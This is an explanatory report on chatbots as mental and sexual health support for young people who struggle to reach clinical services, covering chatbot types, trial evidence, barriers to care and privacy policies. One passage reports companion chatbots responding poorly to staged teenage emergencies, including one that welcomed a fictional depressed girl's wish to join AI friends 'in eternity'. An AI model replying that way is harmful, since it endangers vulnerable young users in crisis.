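# Chatbots as health support for young people who struggle to reach clinical services

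## What kinds of chatbot do young people ask about their health?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, usually by text. Young people ask them about mood, sleep, self-harm, contraception, pregnancy and infections, some because they cannot or will not see a doctor or therapist. A 15-year-old who has felt low for weeks might lie awake at two in the morning and tell a chatbot what no parent, friend or doctor has heard. Woebot Health says in *Solome Tibebu Interviews Our Founder* that people had their longest conversations with its chatbot Woebot, one of the first for therapy, between 2 and 5 a.m. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, cite a nationally representative survey in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, most without telling anyone.

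Public health bodies usually count people aged 10 to 19 as adolescents, and extend "young people" to about 24. Researchers often use other age ranges. Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 13- to 17-year-olds. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 trials in "adolescents and young adults", which they defined as ages 15 to 39, and included trials if more than half of the participants were in that range. An average over such a wide age range may not hold for a 15-year-old.

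In a clinical service, a trained professional assesses a person, takes responsibility for the treatment and can change it if it is not working. Examples include a family doctor's practice, a sexual health clinic and a therapist on a video call, but not a leaflet or a sympathetic teacher. At the children's hospital where Gleason and colleagues ran their trial, every referred patient first had an appointment at which staff made a preliminary diagnosis and judged how urgently the patient needed care. An app that a teenager downloads alone does not provide this kind of care, however good its advice. A chatbot can be part of a clinical service if a clinic supplies it and staff take responsibility for it. In the same trial, when a teenager confirmed being in crisis, clinicians received an alert and contacted a parent or other caregiver.

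### What the chatbot is for

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, help with a wide range of topics, including health. Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or fictional character. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, an article on adolescents' use of Snapchat's My AI, uses the term "social AI" for systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Woebot, deliver health information or a psychological programme.

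Most of the chatbots a 15-year-old is likely to find are general-purpose or companion chatbots. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, excluding any made explicitly for mental health. The ten general-purpose chatbots had a median of about 152 million visits a month, and the fifteen companions had a median of 1.8 million. Nine of the companions set a minimum age of 18, while six of the general-purpose chatbots accepted users from 13. These limits are weak because only nine of the 25 had any procedure for verifying age, and typing in a date of birth counted as one.

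The researchers then presented every chatbot with the same teenage emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians who did not know which chatbot had written each reply judged 25 of 30 replies from general-purpose chatbots appropriate, compared with 10 of 45 from companion chatbots. General-purpose chatbots pointed to a specific source of help in 22 of the 30 conversations, and companions did so in 5 of the 45. The conversations were few and staged, with one investigator playing all the teenagers, and they date from the first half of 2025. The gap is wide enough that saying a teenager consulted "a chatbot" is too vague without saying which kind.

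The categories also overlap. Character.ai, a platform of user-made characters, has carried one called "Licensed CBT Therapist", which has had nearly 20 million chats, according to a report that Golden and Aboujaoude cite. (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment that works on thoughts and behaviour.) A teenager could easily mistake such a character for a purpose-built tool.

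### How the chatbot produces its reply

Chatbots with the same purpose may work differently. Feng and colleagues distinguish three methods. Rule-based systems follow a script, retrieval-based systems choose from prewritten replies, and generative systems compose new text. Suppose the 15-year-old types, "I feel lonely and I can't tell my mother."

A rule-based system uses the teenager's sentence mainly to select the next step in a decision tree. Woebot Health (2024) described how its program sorted a typed problem into a category, such as relationships, sleep, money worries, or symptoms of anxiety or depression. Loneliness had its own scripted response. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) gives the wording, which expressed sympathy and added "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes". Much of the rest of the programme consisted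 of lessons and word games about distorted patterns of thinking. The second half of the sentence, about the mother, would have had no effect unless a writer had prepared a branch for it.

A retrieval-based system compares a teenager's sentence with its stock of prewritten passages and returns the one that fits best. If the stock contains a passage on how to raise a difficult subject with a parent, the teenager may get it. The system cannot combine that passage with one on loneliness into a new answer, and it has no answer to a problem its writers did not foresee.

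Generative systems use a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. They can respond to both halves of the sentence, ask why it is hard to tell the mother, and draft a message to her. A companion chatbot may use the same technology but be instructed to act as a devoted friend, and its reply may not mention the mother at all. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports an extreme case in which the study's fictional depressed girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", and one companion welcomed the idea of a place "where we could be together, free from pain and suffering".

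A chatbot that follows a mood script can't help a user who types "My period is two weeks late." Woebot Health's program included a check for users who had strayed from the prompts, so that it could steer the conversation back. A generative chatbot will answer, probably usefully, but it can also produce a false statement in the same fluent, confident tone, an error that developers call hallucination. Clinicians can read every possible reply in a script before any user does, but nobody can do this for a generative system, so developers have to rely on instructions, filters and testing.

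*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, all at Woebot Health, reports a trial that compared the two approaches directly. For two weeks, 160 adults used either the scripted version of a Woebot product or a version with generative parts. Users confirmed that the generative version had correctly summed up their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted one. The team reviewed all 2,207 generated messages and found none that broke its rules against diagnosis, medical advice and offensive language. Four were undesirable in other ways, including one that told a user who had typed only "hungover" that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The system had strong safeguards, including a filter that kept any message suggesting self-harm from reaching the language model, and the trial excluded people who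 had attempted suicide in the past year. The results are therefore poor evidence of how an ordinary chatbot would perform with an unsupervised 15-year-old.

### From scripts to language models

Health chatbots descend from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s (in 1966, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*). ELIZA picked out a keyword and turned it into a question, so it might have responded to the sentence above by asking to hear more about the mother. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Weizenbaum was surprised that users found ELIZA comforting, although the program understood neither their messages nor its own replies.

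Half a century later, Woebot put a recognised treatment into this format. Alison Darcy founded the company in 2017, and the first trial appeared that June. Fitzpatrick and colleagues, including Darcy, recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety, and randomly assigned them to two weeks of Woebot or to an ebook on depression. Woebot's opening messages compared it to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" and warned that it should not replace therapy. Each conversation began with questions about what the student was doing and feeling, and lasted from about 90 seconds to ten minutes. The team later developed a version for teenagers, which Gleason and colleagues tested.

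Woebot followed a script, which made it predictable but also dull. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* covers several studies in which young people found the content of rule-based mental health chatbots repetitive. A journalist who tried Woebot and its competitor Wysa for Scientific American called the chats "prescriptive and flat". In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could talk about almost any subject and reached 100 million users within two months.

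Woebot Health argued at the time that such models were not ready for mental health care, citing hallucination, chatbots that had called their users bad people, and the danger of training a system to hold attention rather than produce clinical improvement. It still tested 11 language models and ran the comparison trial in October 2023. Darcy said in *People are more willing to disclose to an AI*, a Schweizer Monat interview from before the closure, that 1.5 million people had used the free app and that the company by then worked through healthcare providers.

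The Woebot app closed on 30 June 2025. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported the announcement that April, and noted that the app had special content for teenagers on bullying and body image. In Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), from the health news outlet STAT, Darcy attributes the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, for marketing the product. The FDA had also published no guidance on how to test products that use large language models, so the company did not know what it would have to prove about a generative Woebot. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something outside the FDA's remit.

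That is a founder's account, and it doesn't mention competition. Golden and Aboujaoude attribute the closure partly to regulatory uncertainty and partly to a wider preference for more adaptive, generative systems, which seems right, since anyone could by then talk freely to ChatGPT. Joe Braidwood, by contrast, shut down the AI therapy app Yara after concluding that it was too dangerous, as Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*.

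Purpose-built chatbots are still available. Wysa now uses generative technology within a fixed framework, and newer tools such as Slingshot AI's Ash use language models. Research has moved more slowly. Of the 31 trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed, 18 tested rule-based chatbots, 10 tested retrieval-based ones and only 3 tested generative ones. Most of the trial evidence therefore concerns a different kind of chatbot from the one a teenager uses when talking to ChatGPT.

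### How researchers measure whether a chatbot helps

Trials of chatbots for depression usually rely on the Patient Health Questionnaire. The nine-question version, the PHQ-9, measures how often a person has had symptoms such as low mood or poor sleep over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27, and clinicians usually treat 10 or more as the threshold for concern. A teenager who answers "nearly every day" to three questions and "several days" to two others scores 11. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum is 24. Golden and Aboujaoude warn against trusting scores that a generative chatbot collects in conversation, because rewording or reordering the questions may change how people answer.

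Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers compare their results using the standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An SMD of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. In the first Woebot trial, the chatbot group finished with an average of 11.1 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and the ebook group with 13.7, which the researchers reported as an SMD of 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user finished with a lower score than about two-thirds of the ebook group. SMDs for symptoms often carry a minus sign because lower scores are better.

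Surveys more often report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 girls and 10 of 100 boys have asked a chatbot about their mood, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An adjusted odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups, such as age or family income. Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for how many times as likely an outcome is. Shares of 60% and 40% also give an odds ratio of 2.25, but the first group is only one and a half times as likely to have the outcome.

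A non-inferiority trial tests whether a treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. Gleason and colleagues set a margin of 2 points on the PHQ-8 depression scale when they compared the teenage version of Woebot with group CBT by video. After four weeks, the Woebot group's average score was 0.67 points lower than the CBT group's, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.30 points lower to 0.82 points higher. The end of that range less favourable to Woebot, 0.82 points higher, was within the 2-point margin, so the chatbot counted as non-inferior. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much either group would have improved without help.

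## Why do young people who need care often not get it?

The treatment gap, the share of people with a condition who receive no treatment for it, is wide among the young. Whitney and Peterson (2019) estimated from a 2016 survey of American parents that 49.4% of children with depression, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had received no treatment from a mental health professional in the previous year.

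*Networks of care for the modern adolescent* (White, Soneson and Fazel, 2024) analysed a 2023 survey of 23,927 pupils in England aged 11 to 18. Only 6.8% had received formal support, such as help from a family doctor, a therapist or a specialist service, in the past year. Among pupils with elevated symptoms of depression and anxiety, 42.7% had received support of any kind, including talking to a friend or parent, so the share who went without professional care must be larger than the remaining 57%. That 57% is not strictly a treatment gap, because a high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis and some of these pupils will have recovered without treatment.

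Figures for poorer countries are less certain. *Barriers and facilitators for adolescents seeking mental health care in India* (Kallakuri, Kaistha and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of people with common mental disorders in India go untreated. The South First's news report on this review, *‘They will tell everyone’* (2026), applies the figure to adolescents, but Kallakuri and colleagues say there is very little evidence for that age group.

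Getting care takes several steps, and a young person can stop at any of them. *Perceived barriers and facilitators to mental health help-seeking in young people* (Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen, 2010) describes a model in which a person becomes aware of a problem, tells others about it, identifies a source of help and is willing to confide in that source. A minor often needs a parent's permission as well. There may then be a waiting list, and treatment works only if the young person keeps going back.

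Two systematic reviews counted how often each barrier came up in studies that asked young people themselves. Gulliver and colleagues found 22 studies of people aged about 12 to 25 and analysed the themes in 13 qualitative ones. *Why do children and adolescents (not) seek and access professional help* (Radez, Reardon and colleagues, 2020) covered 53 studies with 54 separate samples, and excluded samples made up only of young adults.

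| Barrier | Gulliver and colleagues: qualitative studies reporting it, out of 13 | Radez and colleagues: share of 54 samples reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | 10 | 76% |
| Confidentiality | 6 (with trust) | 28% |
| Knowledge | 5 (recognising symptoms); 4 (knowing about services) | 53% (both together) |
| Wanting to cope alone | 5 | 39% |
| Access | 4 (time, transport or cost) | 15% (availability of services and waiting times) |

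These figures count the studies that mention each barrier. A barrier mentioned in ten studies may have stopped fewer people than one mentioned in four, and neither review could measure how many young people each barrier kept from care. The ranking also depends on whom researchers asked. Schools supplied 72% of the samples that Radez and colleagues reviewed, and pupils who have never looked for a therapist have little reason to mention waiting lists.

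### Noticing a problem

Young people do not always recognise weeks of low mood as an illness. In one study that Gulliver and colleagues reviewed, young people knew they were distressed but kept stretching their idea of normal to include greater distress, so that they could avoid seeking help. In 35% of the samples that Radez and colleagues reviewed, young people were unsure that their problem was serious enough to need help, or expected it to go away. That expectation is often correct, which makes it hard to argue with. The conditions themselves also make it harder to seek help, because depression saps motivation and anxiety makes a first appointment frightening.

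Adults miss the signs as well. Across 26 Indian studies of adolescents aged 10 to 19, Kallakuri and colleagues found that parents and teachers struggled to tell symptoms from ordinary adolescent behaviour. *Barriers and facilitators of mental health help-seeking behaviours among school-going adolescents*, a review of 12 qualitative studies in sub-Saharan Africa, reports the same difficulty. One teacher wanted to help but did not know "what it looks like when a child needs help". Others said they sometimes mistook emotional problems for indiscipline. A secondary school pupil in Ghana thought only spiritualists such as fetish priests could help a person who heard voices, so families may seek help outside clinics even when a symptom is obvious.

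### Telling someone

Stigma has most of its effect here. All 12 African studies reported it. A girl in one kept to herself because, if people knew, "they will think you are mad". Pupils elsewhere described classmates who mocked anyone they thought should see the counsellor. Boys had a further reason to keep quiet. One called going to somebody to cry and talk "taboo", and Radez and colleagues found the idea that seeking help is a sign of weakness in every study that included only males.

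Many young people also want to manage alone. This was a common answer in nearly all the studies of young people with raised depressive symptoms or a history of self-harm, who most need help. In one survey that Gulliver and colleagues cite, 55% of respondents felt that no person or service could help, and 53% found the problem too personal to tell anyone.

Fear of exposure is partly fear of stigma, as Gulliver and colleagues point out, because young people worry about what peers and family would think. The fear is sometimes justified. One pupil in the African studies heard neighbours whispering about something disclosed in a counselling session. Another went to a counselling office separated from the library by a sheet of plywood, and believed that people could hear. The interview study *Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems* found that teachers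 passed information about pupils to other staff, which damaged trust. In small communities, gossip adds to the risk. *What are the barriers, facilitators and interventions targeting help-seeking behaviours*, a review of 54 studies with 56,821 participants, includes a survey of 201 pupils in rural Australia who named "social proximity and gossip" as barriers, alongside travel and cost.

Young people may not seek care even in an emergency. In one of the few Brazilian studies on the subject, 6 of 12 adolescents did not go to hospital straight after a suicide attempt, according to *Multi-Level Stigma, Discrimination, and Mental Health Care Barriers Among Brazilian Youth*. The study did not establish that stigma was the reason, and 12 people are too few to generalise from.

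Most young people who do tell somebody choose a person they already know. In the English survey, 23.1% of pupils had turned to friends or family for support, and around 80 to 90% of them found it helpful. Pupils rated specialist mental health services, helplines and online support the least helpful. A trusted adult may also help a young person reach a professional. *The Role of Trusted Adults in Shaping Adolescent Health Information Access*, a survey of 790 adolescents in urban India during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that those with such an adult were more likely to have access to a health provider. The survey can't show that the adult led to the access, since a family with money and time may provide both.

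### Getting permission

Unlike an adult, who can book an appointment with a therapist, a minor may need a parent's consent, money and car, and has to explain why they need each one.

The law on consent varies widely between countries. In England, people aged 16 and 17 can consent to treatment much as adults can. Younger children can consent if they fully understand what the treatment involves. This test is called Gillick competence, after a 1985 House of Lords case about contraceptive advice to girls under 16, and the clinician applies it to each patient and each decision. In the United States the rules vary by state. California lets a minor of 12 or over consent to outpatient counselling if the professional considers the child mature enough, although the professional must normally try to involve a parent. Texas generally requires a parent's consent, with exceptions such as counselling to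 prevent suicide. India's Mental Healthcare Act of 2017 makes the legal guardian the representative of anyone under 18 unless a review board orders otherwise, and a minor can be admitted to a psychiatric ward only if that representative applies.

The 15-year-old with a low mood could therefore see a doctor alone in England if the doctor judged them competent, and could probably start counselling alone in California. In Texas the same teenager would usually need a parent to agree, unless suicide came up. A parent who thinks the teenager is just lazy, or who is causing the low mood, can block care by refusing.

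Consent does not guarantee secrecy, because clinicians in all three countries can break confidentiality when a child is in serious danger, and American therapists must report suspected child abuse. These limits protect children, but a teenager can't easily predict where they fall, such as whether admitting to cutting would lead to a call home. A clinician who promises total secrecy may have to break the promise. *Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems* recommends that adults say plainly when they cannot guarantee confidentiality, and never promise it in that case. *General practitioner confidence with adolescent health* (2026), a paper on a trial among Australian family doctors, warns that patients under 18 may also not know they have a right to confidential care.

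Using insurance can reveal a young person's care to their family, even if the clinician keeps it private. Most privately insured American minors are on a parent's policy, and the insurer usually sends the policyholder a statement of the services it has paid for. The family can therefore find out even when a teenager may legally consent to care alone. Treatment on England's National Health Service (NHS) is free, so there is no bill. Cost is also a barrier in itself. In a survey of Australians aged 15 to 17 that both reviews include, half said a psychologist or psychiatrist was too expensive, and a quarter said the same of a doctor. Two-thirds of the studies in which Radez and colleagues found cost to be a barrier were American.

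Parents and adolescents in the same household may see different obstacles. In a Canadian survey of 193 pupils and 110 parents, parents mentioned money and not understanding the child's problem, while pupils mentioned stigma and a belief that nothing would help. Both groups feared coercion. Teenagers may have good reason to fear a parent's involvement, because Radez and colleagues found that young people were less willing to seek help when they saw it as their parents' or teachers' choice.

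### Finding a service

Most young people reach care through a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who treats ordinary illness and refers patients to specialists. *Adolescents' perspectives and experiences of accessing general practitioner services* (Lawrence, Saab and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies of how adolescents experience using GP services. The young people in these studies worried about trust, privacy, communication, transport, cost and a lack of information. They valued doctors who understood them and surgeries open outside normal hours. A large part of the practical problem is that surgery hours clash with school, and the Indian studies describe the same clash with lessons and homework. Privacy matters at least as much as convenient hours to a teenager who needs contraception or a test for an infection.

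In the Australian survey, 28% did not know where to find a psychologist or psychiatrist. In parts of Africa and India there may be none within reach, and where a school counsellor is the only option, they may be unsuitable. A Muslim girl in north-eastern Nigeria said she would not go for counselling because the counsellor was a young man and an unmarried girl should not sit alone with a man from outside her family.

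A referral can also fail. In England, a doctor, school or social worker usually refers a young person to child and adolescent mental health services (CAMHS), the specialist NHS teams. CAMHS mostly accepts moderate to severe cases and directs the others to less intensive help. In *Experiences of youth and caregivers waiting for mental health services*, Han, Burton and colleagues (2026) heard from families who had fallen out of the process and had to start again. One young person went through the process twice because their school had made the first referral incorrectly.

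Others reach care only when they are already in danger. England's Children's Commissioner reported in 2026 that one in four Black children referred to CAMHS were in crisis, compared with 7.4% of white children. Hospitals recorded 75,491 emergency visits for mental health by children aged 6 to 17 in 2025, 36% more than in 2019, according to *Steep rise in primary-aged children attending ED for mental health* (Wilkinson, 2026). The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health blamed a lack of earlier support in the community.

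### Waiting

In the year to March 2025, 1,048,965 children in England had an active referral to mental health services, almost double the number in 2018-19. By the end of that year, 35% of them were still waiting for treatment, and more than 60,000 had waited over two years. Spending rose by 2% in real terms while referrals rose by nearly 10%. The queue does not seem to have shortened since. *Mental health referrals for youngsters hit record high in March* (Fox, 2026) reported 932,822 under-18s with an active referral in that month. At the end of July 2026, 75,739 people had been waiting more than 104 weeks for community mental health services, according to NHS England's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27*, though this figure and the earlier 60,000 may not cover exactly the same services.

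It is harder to say how long a particular teenager will wait. The Commissioner's average wait was 35 days for children who received treatment and 224 days for those who did not. The 35-day average leaves out everyone still in the queue, so it would be a poor guide for someone joining it. Official waits also run only from referral to first contact, which may be just an assessment. Under the definition in *Waiting times for children and young people's mental health services, 2024-25* (2026), a contact can be a conversation between two professionals, although NHS England also publishes figures that count only contacts with the child or family. However, the totals may overstate the wait for a 15-year-old with depression, because some of the longest waits are for autism assessments. Only 13% of children with suspected autism had received treatment by March 2025.

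Han and colleagues interviewed 20 people aged 11 to 17 and 15 parents or other caregivers about what the wait was like. The young people had all joined CAMHS waiting lists in England for short-term treatment, and the study excluded those with the most severe difficulties. None said that their symptoms had eased while they waited. Many had left their assessment with only a crisis line number. "I got angry at myself more often," said one, who also described intrusive thoughts and self-harm.

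Being put on a waiting list harmed some young people. They had taken a long time to find the courage to speak, and the wait seemed like a refusal. One mother said that her daughter had told staff everything that upset her and concluded that they did not want to help. The girl stopped eating and became so underweight that the eating disorder team stepped in. Another parent rang after her son cut his arm, but she never got a reply. He had been on the list for six years and had received one call to see how he was.

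Uncertainty made the wait worse, as most families did not know whether it would last three months or a year. Only two of the people interviewed had received regular updates, and one found them helpful even though the date kept changing. While waiting, young people used websites, apps, breathing exercises, hobbies and school counsellors. These gave some relief, but one young person who had been told to find a hobby said that for some children the problem was "their mental state and trauma".

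Only 20 of the 85 people invited took part, and there was no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show how many would have got worse anyway. Young people also reported getting worse in a larger survey, which the charity YoungMinds carried out in the UK in 2022. Of the 14,000 who responded, 58% said their mental health had deteriorated while they waited for support, and 26% said they had attempted suicide. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures.

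### Staying

Some families in the interviews gave up or declined the help when it finally came because it was not what they needed. One young person had said family therapy was wrong for them, but staff offered it anyway. A mother said her daughter spent her first sessions with a psychiatric nurse accusing him of having ignored her.

Whether young people stay in care depends heavily on seeing the same person each time. One young person, who used a different service while waiting, met someone new at every half-hour appointment and had only five minutes left after explaining everything. The South First quotes a similar finding from the Indian review, that adolescents engaged less when their counsellor changed between sessions. A good first experience also makes it easier to seek help later. Gulliver and colleagues found three studies of what encourages help-seeking, and this was the only factor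 that appeared in all three.

### Shortage of care and reluctance to disclose

Barrier reviews and waiting lists cover young people at different points on the path to care. Waiting lists count children whose problem an adult has already heard about, while school questionnaires also reach many pupils who have told nobody. This helps explain why Radez and colleagues found that stigma was a barrier in 76% of samples and a lack of available services in only 15%, even though hundreds of thousands of English children are on waiting lists.

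Young people go without care for different reasons, and training more therapists would not address all of them. It would help a girl who has stopped eating and would see a therapist if one were available. It would do much less for a boy who thinks crying in front of someone is taboo, or a girl who expects the counsellor to phone her mother, because they need a way to talk that does not expose them. Someone who has not noticed a problem would not take an appointment either, because they would see no reason to go.

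In many cases, care is hard to get and the young person is also reluctant to ask for it. For an American teenager who cannot pay for therapy, the obvious solution is to ask a parent, but that means disclosing the problem. Long waits can also make young people less willing to seek help, as they did for the girl who came to see her assessment as proof that talking was pointless. A service that young people could reach immediately and in private would solve some of this, but it would not necessarily get them treatment, since a teenager can confide in it at two in the morning and still have no one to assess them the next day.

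## Which of these barriers can a chatbot lower?

A 15-year-old can type a worry into a chatbot without asking a parent, booking an appointment or seeing an adult's reaction. Chatbots should therefore help most when the barrier is another person's reaction, and least when treatment is scarce. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), who surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21, attributed the appeal of chatbots to low cost, immediacy and "perceived privacy" (quoted in Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*). That was their interpretation of the figures, and the privacy in particular needs closer examination.

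### Stigma

Stigma works through the fear of being judged, and many people assume that a machine can't judge them. They may therefore speak to a chatbot with less restraint, an effect psychologists call disinhibition.

Surveys and interviews mostly support the idea that chatbots can ease the fear of being judged. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, a qualitative study, many participants felt less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a therapist, especially on sensitive subjects. Liu, Zou and Yang (2026), in *What Drives Patient Preferences for AI Chatbots Over Doctors?*, found that people who perceived more stigma around their health confided more in chatbots. An older study, *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, found that users of the chatbot SimSimi wrote about depressed feelings more often than Twitter users had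 in earlier research. Twitter is public, though, so this may show only that people say more in private. In Edith Cowan University's *AI chatbots could help reduce mental health stigma*, a report on 73 people who had used ChatGPT for their mental health, those who thought it effective were more likely to report less fear of judgement. Everyone in that sample had already chosen to use ChatGPT, and the survey can't show whether the chatbot reduced the fear.

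Experiments are less encouraging. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 adults aged 20 to 77 to imagine themselves in a mental health consultation. Everyone got the same exchange, which began with the patient feeling cut off from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined a doctor in the room, another saw the exchange as a typed chat with a doctor, and the third saw it as a chat with an AI called MindGuideBot. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the typing doctor and 3.85 with the chatbot. The groups did not differ reliably in how uninhibited they felt.

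The gap between the typing doctor and the chatbot was small enough to be chance. The clear result is that people preferred a doctor in the room to either kind of chat. Many in the typing-doctor group also suspected they were reading a machine's messages, and nobody in the study disclosed anything real.

Other experiments had mixed results. Participants disclosed more to a chatbot, and felt more supported, when they believed it was a person (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025, *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, as reported by Dolan, 2025, in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes one study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which people, including those with more social anxiety,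 were less tense with a robot.

These results may be compatible if most people trust a human more, but those who most fear judgement find a machine easier to talk to. An average for adults who would happily see a doctor is a poor guide to how a boy who thinks crying in front of someone is taboo would respond. His realistic alternative to the chatbot may be telling nobody. None of these experiments tested teenagers in his position, so it is plausible but unproven that a chatbot would help them.

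Confiding in a chatbot does not change what classmates think of a pupil who goes to the counsellor, so the stigma itself remains. *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* suggests that chatbots could let young people practise difficult conversations before having them with a therapist, which is a sensible hope. But a teenager who feels better after a late-night chat may also see less reason to tell a person, and most young users tell no one that they use chatbots this way.

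### Confidentiality

Young people who avoid counsellors mostly fear that people they know will find out, and a chatbot helps protect them from that. There is no waiting room, no neighbour to gossip, and no insurance statement posted to the family. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* suggests another reason young people use chatbots, which is that they need not worry that a wrong word will lead to a 911 call and the police.

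This protection can fail if a parent or brother unlocks the phone, because an app normally keeps a word-for-word record of the conversation. A counselling session leaves no such record. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat setting keeps a conversation out of the history, but a user has to know about it and remember to turn it on. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts about serious safety concerns.

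Clinicians and chatbot companies have different duties to keep what a young person says from strangers. A doctor or therapist owes the patient a duty of confidentiality, which professional bodies and courts enforce, with exceptions such as serious danger to a child. In the United States, federal courts also cannot normally force a psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said, because the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for therapy in Jaffee v. Redmond in 1996. A chatbot company owes its users what its own terms and general consumer and data law require.

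Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, internet address and everything the user types or uploads, and monitors content to prevent misuse. Chats that users delete leave the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI keeps them for legal or security reasons or has already separated them from the account of a user who allows training. The anonymity that attracts young people is therefore weaker than it looks. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of sexual health chatbots for ethnic minorities, participants were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health details than details that would identify them, but an ordinary account collects both.

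Companies may also train their models on the chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company may do this with conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business customers by default. The page gives no separate rule for teenagers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the May 2025 policies of six American developers, allowing for a later change by Anthropic, and concluded that all six trained on users' chats by default. The table gives the findings for five of them. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training.

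| Developer and chatbot | Accounts from 13 | Trains on teenagers' chats | Keeps ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | No, 18 and over | Accepts no teenagers under 18 | 30 days if the user opts out of training, otherwise five years |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | Only if the teenager opts in | 18 months by default |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes | Probably, by default | As long as Meta considers necessary |
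| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes | Not if the teenager has signed in | For a limited period |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Probably, by default | Until the user deletes them |

"Probably" means the researchers inferred the answer because the policies did not include one. Every developer also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

People may read the conversations too. King and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI both described human review, and that Google kept reviewed chats for three years, separately from the user's account. Google asked users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. A teenager who followed that advice could not tell Gemini about self-harm. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least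 one user.

Courts can order a company to hand over stored conversations even when the user has nothing to do with the case. News organisations and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but the court refused (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the conversations held "inherently private, sensitive, confidential" information about people with no chance to object. It had its own reasons to resist, but it also stated that all parties agreed on how private the material was. In March a magistrate judge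 ordered it to produce another 88 million logs of the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The risk to any one teenager from this case is small. The orders cover 20 million conversations without identifying details, well under 1% of the tens of billions OpenAI holds. However, someone who describes a school, a town and a stepfather may still be recognisable. Police requests are more direct because they target a particular user's account. OpenAI's (2025) policy on these requests requires legal process that identifies the account and the period, and says the company may sometimes disclose data to authorities outside the United States. Its privacy policy also allows it to share data to protect the safety of users or the public.

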